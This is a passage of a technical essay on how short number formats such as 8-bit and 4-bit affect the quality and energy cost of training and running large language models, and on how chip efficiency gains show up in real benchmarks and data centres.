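A short-format operation is as useful as a longer one if the finished model works equally well. By that test, 8-bit operations are about as good as 16-bit ones for training and running large language models. 4-bit operations are good enough to run most models, and Nvidia has used them to train models of up to 550 billion parameters with a small loss of quality. Moving training from 8 bits to 4 saves less than the twofold difference on data sheets suggests, because some layers need longer formats and the model may need extra training to reach the same quality. So far, developers have used formats below 4 bits mainly to store models.

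### Three ways to use short numbers

To run a language model, a chip multiplies the model's weights by its activations, the intermediate results computed from the input. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to shorten these numbers. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, so that the model learns values that still work after rounding, but the chip still multiplies longer numbers during training. Low-precision training does the training multiplications in the short format, so it is the only one of the three that makes training more efficient.

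A model with 4-bit weights does not necessarily do 4-bit operations. Matrix circuits generally need both inputs in the same format, so when the formats differ, the chip uses the circuit for the longer one. Nvidia offers its Nemotron 3 Ultra model as a single 4-bit file that works on two generations of chips. On the H100's generation, which has no 4-bit matrix circuits, the software combines the 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. On Blackwell chips, both inputs have 4 bits, so of the two generations, only Blackwell does the 4-bit operations included in the lowest-format trend.

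### Running models at 4 bits

In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia compares a 16-bit model with its released version in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Across 13 of the benchmarks, the 4-bit version scored an average of 0.24 percentage points lower. It did worse on eight, better on three and the same on two. The largest drop was from 24.4% to 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Both versions scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing software.

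A model also uses more energy if it produces more tokens (words or parts of words) to reach the same result. Nvidia's counts show no consistent change for the 4-bit version, which produced 9% more tokens on one software test and 9% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

Small models can lose more accuracy when their numbers are shortened. *KBBQ* (2026) rounded both the weights and the activations of trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Applying a suitable rotation to the numbers before rounding improved accuracy by 0.5 points for a Llama model in NVFP4 and by 7.1 points for a Qwen model in MXFP4. Plain rounding had therefore lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by about 7 points or more.

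Kumar and colleagues found a pattern in which models suffer most. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, before and after rounding the weights of finished models. The increase followed this formula:

added loss = *C* × (*D*ᵃ ÷ *N*ᵇ) × e^(−*P*/*γ*)

*D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *P* the number of bits after rounding. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. The exponents *a* and *b* were similar, so the damage depends mostly on the number of training tokens per parameter. One explanation is that training on more data stores more information in each weight, so rounding the weights loses more.

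With enough training data, the damage from rounding grows faster than the model improves, so further training makes the rounded model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) reports that Ouyang and colleagues also found that fully trained models lose more than undertrained ones. The effect should be strongest in small models with long training runs. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to Kumar and colleagues, while Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 36.

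Several developers now avoid much of this damage with quantization-aware training. The technical report *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes software that rounds weights to MXFP4 and converts them back to a longer format before each multiplication. A graph of rounding looks like a staircase, with a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would give the training algorithm no information about how to improve the weights. The software therefore ignores the rounding when it calculates the updates.

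In InfiX-V1, this applies only to the experts, which are parallel sub-networks that hold most of the weights. Only a few of them run for each token. Everything else, including all activations, stays at 16 bits. Moonshot describes similar training with INT4 in its model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking* and calls the resulting twofold speed-up lossless. Its successor, *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations. These models use less memory and move less data, but their multiplications count as 8-bit or 16-bit operations.

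### Why training is harder

Running a typical layer takes one matrix multiplication, which computes the layer's output. Training it takes two more to compute gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each activation or weight changed slightly. About two thirds of the arithmetic in training therefore involves gradients, which lose more accuracy in short formats than weights do.

Many gradients are too small for FP4. Block scaling maps the largest number in each group to 6, and FP4 rounds anything up to 0.25 to zero. A gradient smaller than 1/24 of the largest in its group therefore becomes zero, and a single outlier can do this to most of a group.

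Rounding to the nearest value also introduces bias. Suppose a gradient has a scaled value of 0.2 at every step. Ordinary rounding turns it into 0 each time, so the weight never moves. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with odds that depend on the distance to each neighboring value. Since 0.2 is 40% of the way from 0 to 0.5, it becomes 0.5 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average stays at 0.2, but each step is noisier.

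Rotations reduce the effect of outliers. The chip multiplies each group of numbers by a Hadamard matrix with some signs flipped at random. The matrix's entries are all 1 or −1, multiplied by a common scale factor. Such a rotation turns the four numbers (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value. If the chip rotates both inputs the same way, the rotations cancel out in the product, so only the rounding error changes.

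Another problem is that the chip groups weights by row when it computes the output and by column when it computes gradients. The same weight can round to different values in the two calculations, and the gradient then belongs to a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) solves this by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights one scale for both calculations.

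In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD (2026) describe a further problem that mostly appears late in training. The training software keeps a higher-precision copy of each weight and rounds it for every multiplication. If the scaled weight drifts between 2.49 and 2.51, its rounded value jumps between 2 and 3. The researchers look for weights whose rounded value has moved more than four times as far as the higher-precision copy over 200 steps, and reset each one to the value it currently rounds to.

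The last remedy is to keep some layers in a longer format. The researchers behind *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) combined the main remedies with their own correction for outliers, called HCP, then removed them one at a time:

| Training method | Loss above 16-bit training |
|---|---|
| All remedies | 0.59% |
| Without stochastic rounding | 0.66% |
| Without rotations | 0.73% |
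| Without square weight blocks | 0.75% |
| Without longer formats in the last four layers | 0.91% |
| Nvidia's 2025 method | 0.94% |

Keeping the last layers longer mattered most, which is inconvenient because it is also the remedy that gives up the most energy savings.

### 8-bit training

The Chinese company DeepSeek did much to establish 8-bit training at scale with a model it released in late 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most of the matrix multiplications in training used FP8. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the parts that DeepSeek kept in longer formats, including the attention operations, the output layer and the part that chooses between experts. DeepSeek gave each strip of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scaling factor.

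The H100's generation of chips keeps only about 14 bits of precision in the running total of an FP8 multiplication, so DeepSeek's software moved the partial total to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the engineers tested the method on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters before using it. The review *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the loss on both models stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

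There was still reason to doubt 8-bit training at the time. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argued that DeepSeek would not have needed custom software if earlier 8-bit methods had been stable and economical, and it called for stricter tests of whether new methods match 16-bit training. Two years later the question looks mostly settled. Nvidia's 2025 study used an 8-bit model as the standard for judging 4-bit training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens in an 8-bit framework. In the later stages, DeepSeek used quantization-aware training to reduce parts of the model, including the expert weights, to 4 bits.

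### 4-bit training

Nvidia's 2025 study trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once in NVFP4. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of training, and the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end. On benchmarks the two were hard to tell apart, except in coding:

| Average score | 8-bit training | 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|
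| General knowledge | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Code | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Common sense | 77.3 | 76.8 |

Nvidia suggests the coding result may be noise. That is plausible, but then the 4-bit model's 2.3-point lead on multilingual tests may be noise too.

Later runs were larger or had smaller gaps. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. Nvidia used NVFP4 to train the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion tokens, and then to train the much larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

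| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2025 study | 12 | 10 | just over 1.5% | 8-bit training |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense model | 8 | 1 | under 1.2% | 16-bit training |
| Agrusa and colleagues, model with experts | 30 | 1 | under 0.81% | 16-bit training |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 | 20 | under 0.4% | short 16-bit continuations |

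The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is probably too low. Training a second copy entirely at 16 bits would have been very expensive, so Nvidia copied the model at three points and continued each copy at 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. This measures only the damage that switching to 16 bits repairs quickly, so the full gap could be larger. In the copies made after 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap grew from about 0.27% to 0.33% and was still growing when the test ended.

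The loss also rose suddenly twice during the Nemotron 3 Ultra run. Nvidia traced the first failure to a running total of gradients that engineers had cut from 32 bits to 16, and restoring the 32 bits fixed it. The cause of the second is unknown. Switching everything to 16 bits did not stop it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not keeping it going, though earlier 4-bit training could have contributed. Nvidia responded by going back to an earlier copy of the model and ending training sooner than planned.

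Researchers disagree about whether 4-bit training will always need some layers in longer formats. Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model failed after 300 billion tokens when every eligible layer used NVFP4, even with their best method. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) changes the format of the scale factors. Scales are never negative, so the paper uses the sign bit as an extra exponent bit. In a single run of each setup, the paper's 8-billion-parameter model trained smoothly with all 112 eligible layers at 4 bits and no rotations, while standard NVFP4 under similar conditions had repeated spikes in loss. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short or single runs are weak evidence here.

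A model can also fail to learn facts without much change in its average loss. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times in the training data. NVFP4 models needed 1.32 times as many exposures as 16-bit models to recall the same share of the facts, although the losses differed by only 0.5%. When they mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the ratio was 1.52 and the loss gap 2%. Some of the difference came from using 4-bit arithmetic during testing, since the ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30 when the tests used 16-bit arithmetic.

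Lu and Zhang attribute much of this disadvantage to noise in the gradients. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Rounding noise raises that estimate, so useful updates get smaller. If the noise were as strong as the gradient's ordinary variation, the average useful step would shrink by a factor of √2. Larger steps did not solve the problem, because they also amplified the noise. Lu and Zhang simulated the 4-bit arithmetic in software and tested models with at most about 100 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

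### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar and colleagues also proposed a general rule for the value of short formats in training. They trained 465 models, with 30 to 220 million parameters in the main experiments, and found that reducing the number of bits had about the same effect as removing parameters. The effective parameter count is

*N*_eff = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/*γ*))³

where *P* is the number of bits and *γ* measures sensitivity to rounding. The expression is cubed because weights, activations and stored attention data each contribute one factor. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its number of bits, so a shorter format pays for a larger model. With *γ* = 4, the formula gives these values:

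| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Effective parameters per unit of cost (8-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 0.73 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.38 |

The value of 4 is an illustration, not the paper's fitted constant, but it reproduces the paper's two main conclusions, that the best format for training has 7 to 8 bits and that going below 4 bits requires a model more than four times as large.

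Later work kept the idea of an effective parameter count but revised the numbers. The method in *QuEST* (2025) made training stable even with 1-bit weights and activations. With the same resources, 4 bits gave slightly better results than 3 and clearly better results than any longer format, which lowered the best precision from 7 or 8 bits to about 4. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the original formula predicted poorly at low precision and replaced its single bit count with separate terms for exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size.

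Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model also fits the original formula badly. According to the table, training it at 4 bits instead of 8 should have been equivalent to removing about 60% of its parameters, which is hard to reconcile with its benchmark scores. Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to integer formats and much smaller models, and Nvidia used techniques designed for 4-bit training. The formula therefore describes particular methods rather than a fixed property of short numbers.

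### How much of the twofold saving remains?

At peak efficiency, a 4-bit operation on the B200 takes half the energy of an 8-bit one. If 4-bit training needs *x*% more operations to reach the same loss, the net gain is

2 ÷ (1 + *x*/100)

| Extra operations | Net energy gain from 8 bits to 4 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 5% | 1.90 |
| 20% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues measured *x* directly for a 20-billion-parameter model. Training at 16 bits reached the target loss after 15,360 steps. Training in MXFP4 took 16,128 steps (5% more) with the correction for jumping weights and 20% more without it. Training at 8 bits is close enough to training at 16 that these values of *x* are also a reasonable guide to going from 8 bits to 4.

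The 5% figure is imprecise because Wang and colleagues checked the loss only every 768 steps, which is the difference between 15,360 and 16,128. The real overhead could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%. The run also covered only about 2 billion tokens, far too few to show the problems that Agrusa and colleagues saw after hundreds of billions.

Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats allows a rough estimate for longer runs. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, the loss was about 2.5% above 16-bit training for MXFP4 and 1.5% for NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, a difference of one percentage point. If that rate compounds, closing the 1.5% gap in the 12-billion-parameter study would take about 59% more training, for a net gain of 1.26 times. Closing a 0.4% gap would take 13% more, for a net gain of 1.77 times. The rate comes from a single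 model, and extra data helps less as a run gets longer, so frontier models could need more additional training than this.

Developers can also close part of the gap by finishing training in a longer format. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained a model in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and planned to train on the remaining 1.5 trillion at 16 bits. The NVFP4 stage was only about 20% faster than 16-bit training would have been, because much of the work lies outside the 4-bit multiplications.

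The longer layers reduce the gain further. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model kept 16% of its linear layers at 16 bits. If every layer does the same amount of work and an 8-bit operation costs one unit of energy, the average cost on a B200 is

0.16 × 2 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.74

The efficiency gain over doing everything at 8 bits is then a factor of 1.35 even if the model needs no extra training, and 1.13 if it needs 20% more operations. Nvidia's researchers say the sensitive layers could use MXFP8 instead of 16 bits, which would cut the average energy per operation to 0.58 times that of an 8-bit operation and raise the gain to 1.72.

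The choice to keep some layers at 16 bits matters more on Rubin. By its data-sheet figures, a 16-bit operation uses 4.4 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, so doing 16% of the work at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits would use about 12% more energy than training entirely at 8 bits. Rubin's 16-bit operations probably use less energy than its rated power implies, but developers will still have a strong reason to remove 16-bit layers from their training methods.

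### Is 4 bits the practical floor?

A ternary weight can be −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The chip needs no multiplier for such a weight, because it only has to add the other number, subtract it or skip it. Kumar and colleagues cite BitNet, a line of work that trains language models with binary or ternary weights, as a sign of how far the trend might go, but Lu and Zhang mention work by Paudel and Sheshappanavar in which ternary training collapsed.

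For the largest models, the evidence on using fewer than 4 bits is about storing numbers rather than doing arithmetic on them. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a community version of Kimi K3, stores the expert weights in an average of about 2.5 bits each, using 2, 3 or 4 bits depending on the layer. Its activations have 8 or 16 bits, so the chip does no 2-bit arithmetic. Rubin's 3-bit mode likewise involves no 3-bit arithmetic.

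The best argument for stopping at 4 bits is that shorter formats would save little more energy while making quality much harder to maintain. 4-bit training already needs several remedies to stay close to 8-bit quality, and a 2-bit format has only four possible values. Halving the length again would also save less energy than the step from 8 bits to 4, because the additions would not shrink with it. QuEST supports this argument, because its method could train at 1 bit but gave the best results for the resources used at 4 bits.

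This floor may not be fixed, because earlier estimates of it depended on the methods of the time. The estimated optimum fell from 7 or 8 bits to about 4 within a few months, after researchers found a better training method. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) continues this work for weights with very few bits, again using an effective parameter count that falls as precision falls. New scale formats or training algorithms could lower the optimum again.

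The evidence so far supports 4 bits as the minimum for matrix arithmetic in large models, though weights can be stored in fewer. This is a limit of current methods and chips, and nobody has shown that it is fundamental. Even for 4-bit training the evidence is narrow, since the largest documented runs come from Nvidia, which sells the hardware, and DeepSeek still trained its 2026 model mainly at 8 bits.

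## Do the gains appear when real models run?

Real models use less energy on more efficient chips, but the savings rarely match the ratio on the data sheet. Between two small Nvidia cards released five years apart, work per joule on the same 8-bit image classifier grew about 21% a year, close to the fixed-format trend for peak efficiency. Language models depend heavily on memory when they write text, so a chip's achieved efficiency can fall below 2% of its peak. Operation counts can also understate the gains, because the amount of text a chip can produce has recently grown much faster than its arithmetic speed.

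### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, running the model again for each token because each one depends on those before it.

Reading the prompt and writing the reply both take about two operations per parameter for each token, but they differ in how many times the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory. With a 2,000-token prompt, the chip can use each weight 2,000 times per fetch. When it writes a single token, it uses each weight once, so it moves as much data for that token as it did for the whole prompt.

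Serving several users together helps, because one pass through the weights then produces a token for each of them. The number of users served in a pass is the batch size. A very simple model of speed, which kipply (2022), in *Transformer Inference Arithmetic*, found to fit real results well, compares two times:

time per pass = the larger of (weight data ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

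Nvidia's B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. At 8 bits, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters fill 70 gigabytes, so reading them takes 8.75 milliseconds. Computing one token takes 140 billion operations, or 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. The arithmetic circuits are therefore busy about 0.4% of the time with a batch of 1 and 23% with a batch of 64. Arithmetic becomes the limit only at a batch of around 280.

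Switching everything to 4 bits halves both times, so the model runs twice as fast at any batch size. But with small batches, none of the speed-up comes from faster arithmetic.

### A worked example at 8 and 4 bits

In the same example, the B200 at peak efficiency uses 0.22 picojoules for an 8-bit operation and 0.11 for a 4-bit one. These figures overstate the energy used by arithmetic alone because they include power for the rest of the chip. By comparison, DRAM access uses about 3.2 picojoules per bit, based on Horowitz's figure adjusted for the later 6.3-fold improvement.

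Reading 70 billion 8-bit weights then takes 1.8 joules per pass, however many users share it, and the arithmetic takes 0.03 joules per token. The table's middle column is for a model that stores its weights in 4 bits but converts them to 8 bits before multiplying.

| Task | 8-bit throughout | 4-bit weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, batch of 1 | 1,820 | 930 | 910 |
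| Writing, batch of 64 | 59 | 45 | 30 |
| Reading a 2,000-token prompt | 32 | 32 | 16 |

*Estimated energy in millijoules per token, for weights and arithmetic only.*

Shortening everything to 4 bits halves the energy in all three rows, but for different reasons. With a batch of 1, about 98% of the saving comes from moving less data, so an older chip without 4-bit circuits would benefit almost as much. With a batch of 64, memory and arithmetic contribute about equally to the saving. When the chip processes a prompt, 4-bit storage saves almost no energy, and the saving depends on 4-bit multiplication.

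Batching saves far more energy than either change. Serving 64 users at once instead of 1 cuts the energy per token about 31-fold at 8 bits, on the same chip and with the same number format. An operator who halves the number of bits per value but can fill only half as many places in each batch could gain nothing.

The estimate leaves out the power that the chip's other circuits draw while they wait for memory, which makes all the real figures higher, particularly for small batches. It also leaves out the key-value cache, where the model keeps attention data for every earlier token in a conversation. A typical 70-billion-parameter model, such as Meta's Llama 3, stores about 164,000 numbers per token. At 8 bits, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 1.3 gigabytes, and 64 such conversations take 84 gigabytes, more than the model's weights.

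Users can't share this cache, because each has a different conversation. The chip in the example would read 154 gigabytes per pass, and shortening only the weights to 4 bits would cut that by 23%, to 119. To get the full twofold saving in long conversations, developers have to shorten the numbers in the cache as well.

### Two small cards, five years apart

Nvidia's T4 (2018) and its successor, the L4 (2023), have almost the same rated power, 70 and 72 watts, which makes them convenient for measuring efficiency growth at a fixed number format. In *DEEP-GAP*, Palaniappan (2026) ran three versions of ResNet, an image classifier, on both cards at batch sizes from 1 to 512. The table gives the best speeds for the middle-sized version, ResNet-50. The paper reports images per second, so the last column uses rated power to convert the results to growth in images per joule.

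| Format | T4 (images per second) | L4 (images per second) | Gain in speed | Growth in images per joule, a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 382 | 1,068 | 2.8-fold | 22% |
| FP16 | 849 | 1,928 | 2.3-fold | 17% |
| INT8 | 5,066 | 13,388 | 2.6-fold | 21% |

All three rates are well below Moore's law's rate of 41% a year, but higher than the rate calculated from the data sheets. The L4's peak 8-bit efficiency is about 3.4 trillion dense operations per joule, 1.8 times the T4's, an increase of only 13% a year. One likely reason for the difference is that the T4's peak figure is too high.

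The gain also depends on the network. At 8 bits, the largest version of ResNet ran 2.6 times as fast on the L4 as on the T4, but the smallest ran 4.4 times as fast. The L4 has a much larger on-chip cache, and a small network may benefit more because a greater share of its data fits there.

ResNet-50 needs about 8.2 billion operations per image, so at these speeds the T4 did 42 trillion useful operations a second at 8 bits, or 32% of its peak, and the L4 did 110 trillion, or 45%. If both cards drew their rated power, that is roughly 0.6 trillion operations per joule for the T4 and 1.5 trillion for the L4. Image classifiers reuse each weight many times per image, which makes them easier to run efficiently than language models generating text.

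Comparing formats on the same card is less informative because Palaniappan ran the INT8 tests with TensorRT, Nvidia's optimizing software, and the others with PyTorch in its basic mode. Both cards were about six to seven times as fast at INT8 as at FP16. If the shorter format doubled the speed, as it usually does, the better software multiplied it by a further three or more.

### Measured power across MLPerf rounds

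Rated power only approximates the electricity a system uses. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes an industry benchmark that measures actual use. Companies run a standard model to a required accuracy, and for inference they connect the equipment to a certified power meter. The result covers the whole system, including its general-purpose processors and fans. Large training clusters are harder to meter, so their operators combine readings from built-in sensors with estimates for the network. The benchmark excludes cooling equipment outside the servers.

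The study has 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, ranging from milliwatt sensors to data-centre servers. Efficiency has risen overall, but at very different rates across models. For older models such as ResNet and the speech recognizer RNN-T, gains had nearly stopped in the most recent rounds. For the language models GPT-J and Llama 2, efficiency rose more than 100-fold in about a year.

The 100-fold figure mostly reflects how inefficient the first attempts were, because no chip improves that much in a year. When a model is new to the benchmark, engineers have not yet tuned their software for it, so early results are poor and leave room for large gains. By the time a model is as familiar as ResNet, engineers have made most of the software gains and further progress depends on hardware. The 100-fold figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting future gains.

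Tschand and colleagues also tried to separate the causes:

| Change | Gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|
| Successive versions of one AI chip, with comparable software | 4-fold |
| Shorter number formats, within the accuracy target | up to 70% |
| Software alone, on comparable hardware | up to 28% |

The 70% gain is below the 100% that data sheets list for halving the number of bits, as one would expect, since the power used by fans, processors and memory does not also halve. In the first row, speed rose only about 1.5-fold while power fell by a factor of about 2.7, so a comparison of speed alone would have missed most of the improvement.

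Their figures for training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 show that achieved efficiency can fall sharply without any change in the chips. Using 64 times as many accelerators cut training time by 93%, about a 14-fold speed-up, but raised energy use 3.8-fold. The larger cluster therefore did about a quarter as much useful work per joule, presumably because its chips spent more time exchanging data or waiting for each other. Operators accept this because they want training runs to finish in days rather than months.

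Tschand and colleagues also report that the best MLPerf training results became 32 times as fast after 2018. They compare this favourably with Moore's law, but the comparison is of speed, not energy.

### Correct answers per joule

A chip can do more operations per joule even if the model running on it uses those operations inefficiently. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) accounted for the quality of the output in *Intelligence per Watt* by dividing a model's accuracy by the power or energy it used. They tested more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer on over a million questions, with hardware from Apple, AMD, Nvidia and SambaNova. Each chip handled one question at a time while software read the accelerator's power draw every 50 milliseconds. Such readings can be off by 10% to 15%.

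Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per joule rose 18-fold. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 5.9. Accuracy per watt rose only 5.3-fold. The two measures differ because a chip that answers in half the time at the same power uses half the energy, but its accuracy per watt stays the same. Accuracy per joule is the better measure for questions about electricity use.

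The factor of 3.1 for models matches the rise, from 23.2% to 71.3%, in the share of questions that the best local model could answer as well as a much larger one. That share can't exceed 100%, so raising it further could add at most another factor of 1.4 on the same questions.

Only the hardware factor, 5.9-fold in two years, is comparable with operations per joule. It may reflect more than two years of hardware development, which would help explain why it looks far faster than any trend in chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention that their 2023 model fits at 4 bits on Nvidia's Quadro RTX 6000, a card from 2018, and their 2025 model on Apple's M4 Max, from 2024. If the comparison uses those two chips, the hardware gain took six years and averages 34% a year. Both models would also have 4-bit weights, so this would be close to the gain for a fixed number format.

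Each chip handled one question at a time, so the results mostly reflect memory speed and idle power, as in the first row of the worked example. Data-centre chips still got at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of local chips running the same models. Large batches would probably widen that lead.

There seems to be no comparably careful public test that runs the same model in FP8 and FP4 on a Blackwell chip and measures the power with a meter. The twofold saving from 8 bits to 4 on current hardware is therefore based on data sheets and calculations like the one above.

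### When operation counts understate progress

Most of the evidence so far shows real models gaining less than expected from the peak figures. But for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, recent hardware has improved by more than expected from its peak figures. An agent's context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so memory capacity and the links between chips matter a great deal.

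*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and communication between chips as well as their arithmetic speed. The index expresses each chip's capacity as a multiple of that of Nvidia's GB300. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), it puts the GB300 at roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agent work, although the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast.

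The GB300 also has twice the rated power, at 1,400 watts compared with 700. Its advantage per joule is therefore about 12-fold on the index and 1.26-fold in peak 8-bit operations. The index figure is a modelled estimate for a type of work that especially suits the newer system.

Such a large gap can arise from differences in memory capacity. If a model's weights fill 500 gigabytes, eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes of memory between them, have 140 left for users' conversations. Eight B300s, which use the same silicon as the GB300, have about 2,300 gigabytes and leave 1,800. Memory grows 3.6-fold, but the space for conversations, and therefore the largest possible batch, grows 13-fold. In a larger batch, each read of the weights serves more users.

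Connections between chips add to this. The GB300 comes in racks where 72 chips exchange data at high speed, and the B300 in boxes of eight. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by the index, each chip in the rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in the box. The silicon is the same, so the difference comes from the wiring alone.

The effect is smaller across all AI chips because many older ones remain in service. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with sales data and estimates that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures efficiency. Dividing the first by the second removes most of that growth and shows that an average unit of 8-bit capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

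Nvidia reports even larger gains for Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 on coding agents, based on Nvidia's own measurements. Three months later, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a gain of more than 10 times over the previous generation on a new MLPerf benchmark. Rubin's peak 4-bit efficiency is only about 1.8 times that of the GB300, so nearly all of the reported gain would have to come from memory, networking, software and the choice of test conditions.

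Test conditions can greatly change the results. Nexithon Technologies quotes two MLPerf results for Rubin racks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user. With five, it produced 804, or 161 per user. Total output differs 61-fold on the same class of hardware. If a test requires a speed per user that the older system can reach only by handling very few requests at once, the newer one will appear many times more efficient. The gap will shrink if the required speed is lower.

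The AA-AgentPerf benchmark from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt of measured power. It fixes the speed that each user must receive. The result measures achieved efficiency in terms that matter to an operator, but it can't be converted into operations per joule.

Some operations also do no useful work. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which eight B300 chips served 512 coding sessions for eight hours. When the chips used only their own memory, the cache ran out of room, and 60% of the prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the same session. Adding shared flash storage for the old results raised output per chip 3.7-fold. The system without this storage may well have performed more operations per joule, because repeating calculations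 kept its arithmetic circuits busy.

### From the chip to the building

Power for the chips is less than half of what an AI data centre uses. Epoch AI estimates the rest with three multipliers, based mainly on Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems running at full load. A server uses 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, all the computing equipment uses 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the building uses 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment:

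1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

| Part of the data centre | Share of power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as processors and links between chips | 22% |
| Network switches and management computers | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 29% |

At its peak, one chip in a GB200 system does 8.3 trillion dense 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 2.44 gives 3.4 trillion per joule for the whole building. Real sites will differ, partly because some cooling systems are up to twice as efficient as others.

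These overheads lower the level of efficiency but affect its growth only if they change. If better cooling cut the last multiplier from 1.4 to 1.2, the site would become 17% more efficient, which is less than a typical year's growth at a fixed format. Such gains can't be repeated many times because the multiplier can't go below 1. If only the chips improve, the site gains less than they do. For example, if a new GPU did the same work on half the power but everything else in the building drew as much as before, the site's total power would fall by only about 20%.

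AMD measures energy efficiency for a whole rack. It aims for a 20-fold gain between 2024 and 2030, or 65% a year, and reports a fourfold gain by 2026. Its index combines sustained arithmetic speed with memory and network bandwidth. Arithmetic counts for 70% of the index for training and 45% for inference. The power figure includes fans and pumps inside the rack but not the cooling plant.

AMD assumes that models will keep moving to shorter number formats, so its fourfold gain should be compared with the lowest-format trend. The move from 8 bits to 4 could account for up to one of the two doublings. If it accounted for a full doubling, everything else would contribute about one doubling in two years, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law and much faster than the fixed-format trend for single chips. Part of that difference may arise because AMD's index includes bandwidth, so it can rise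 even when operations per joule stay the same.

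## How much further can energy per operation fall?

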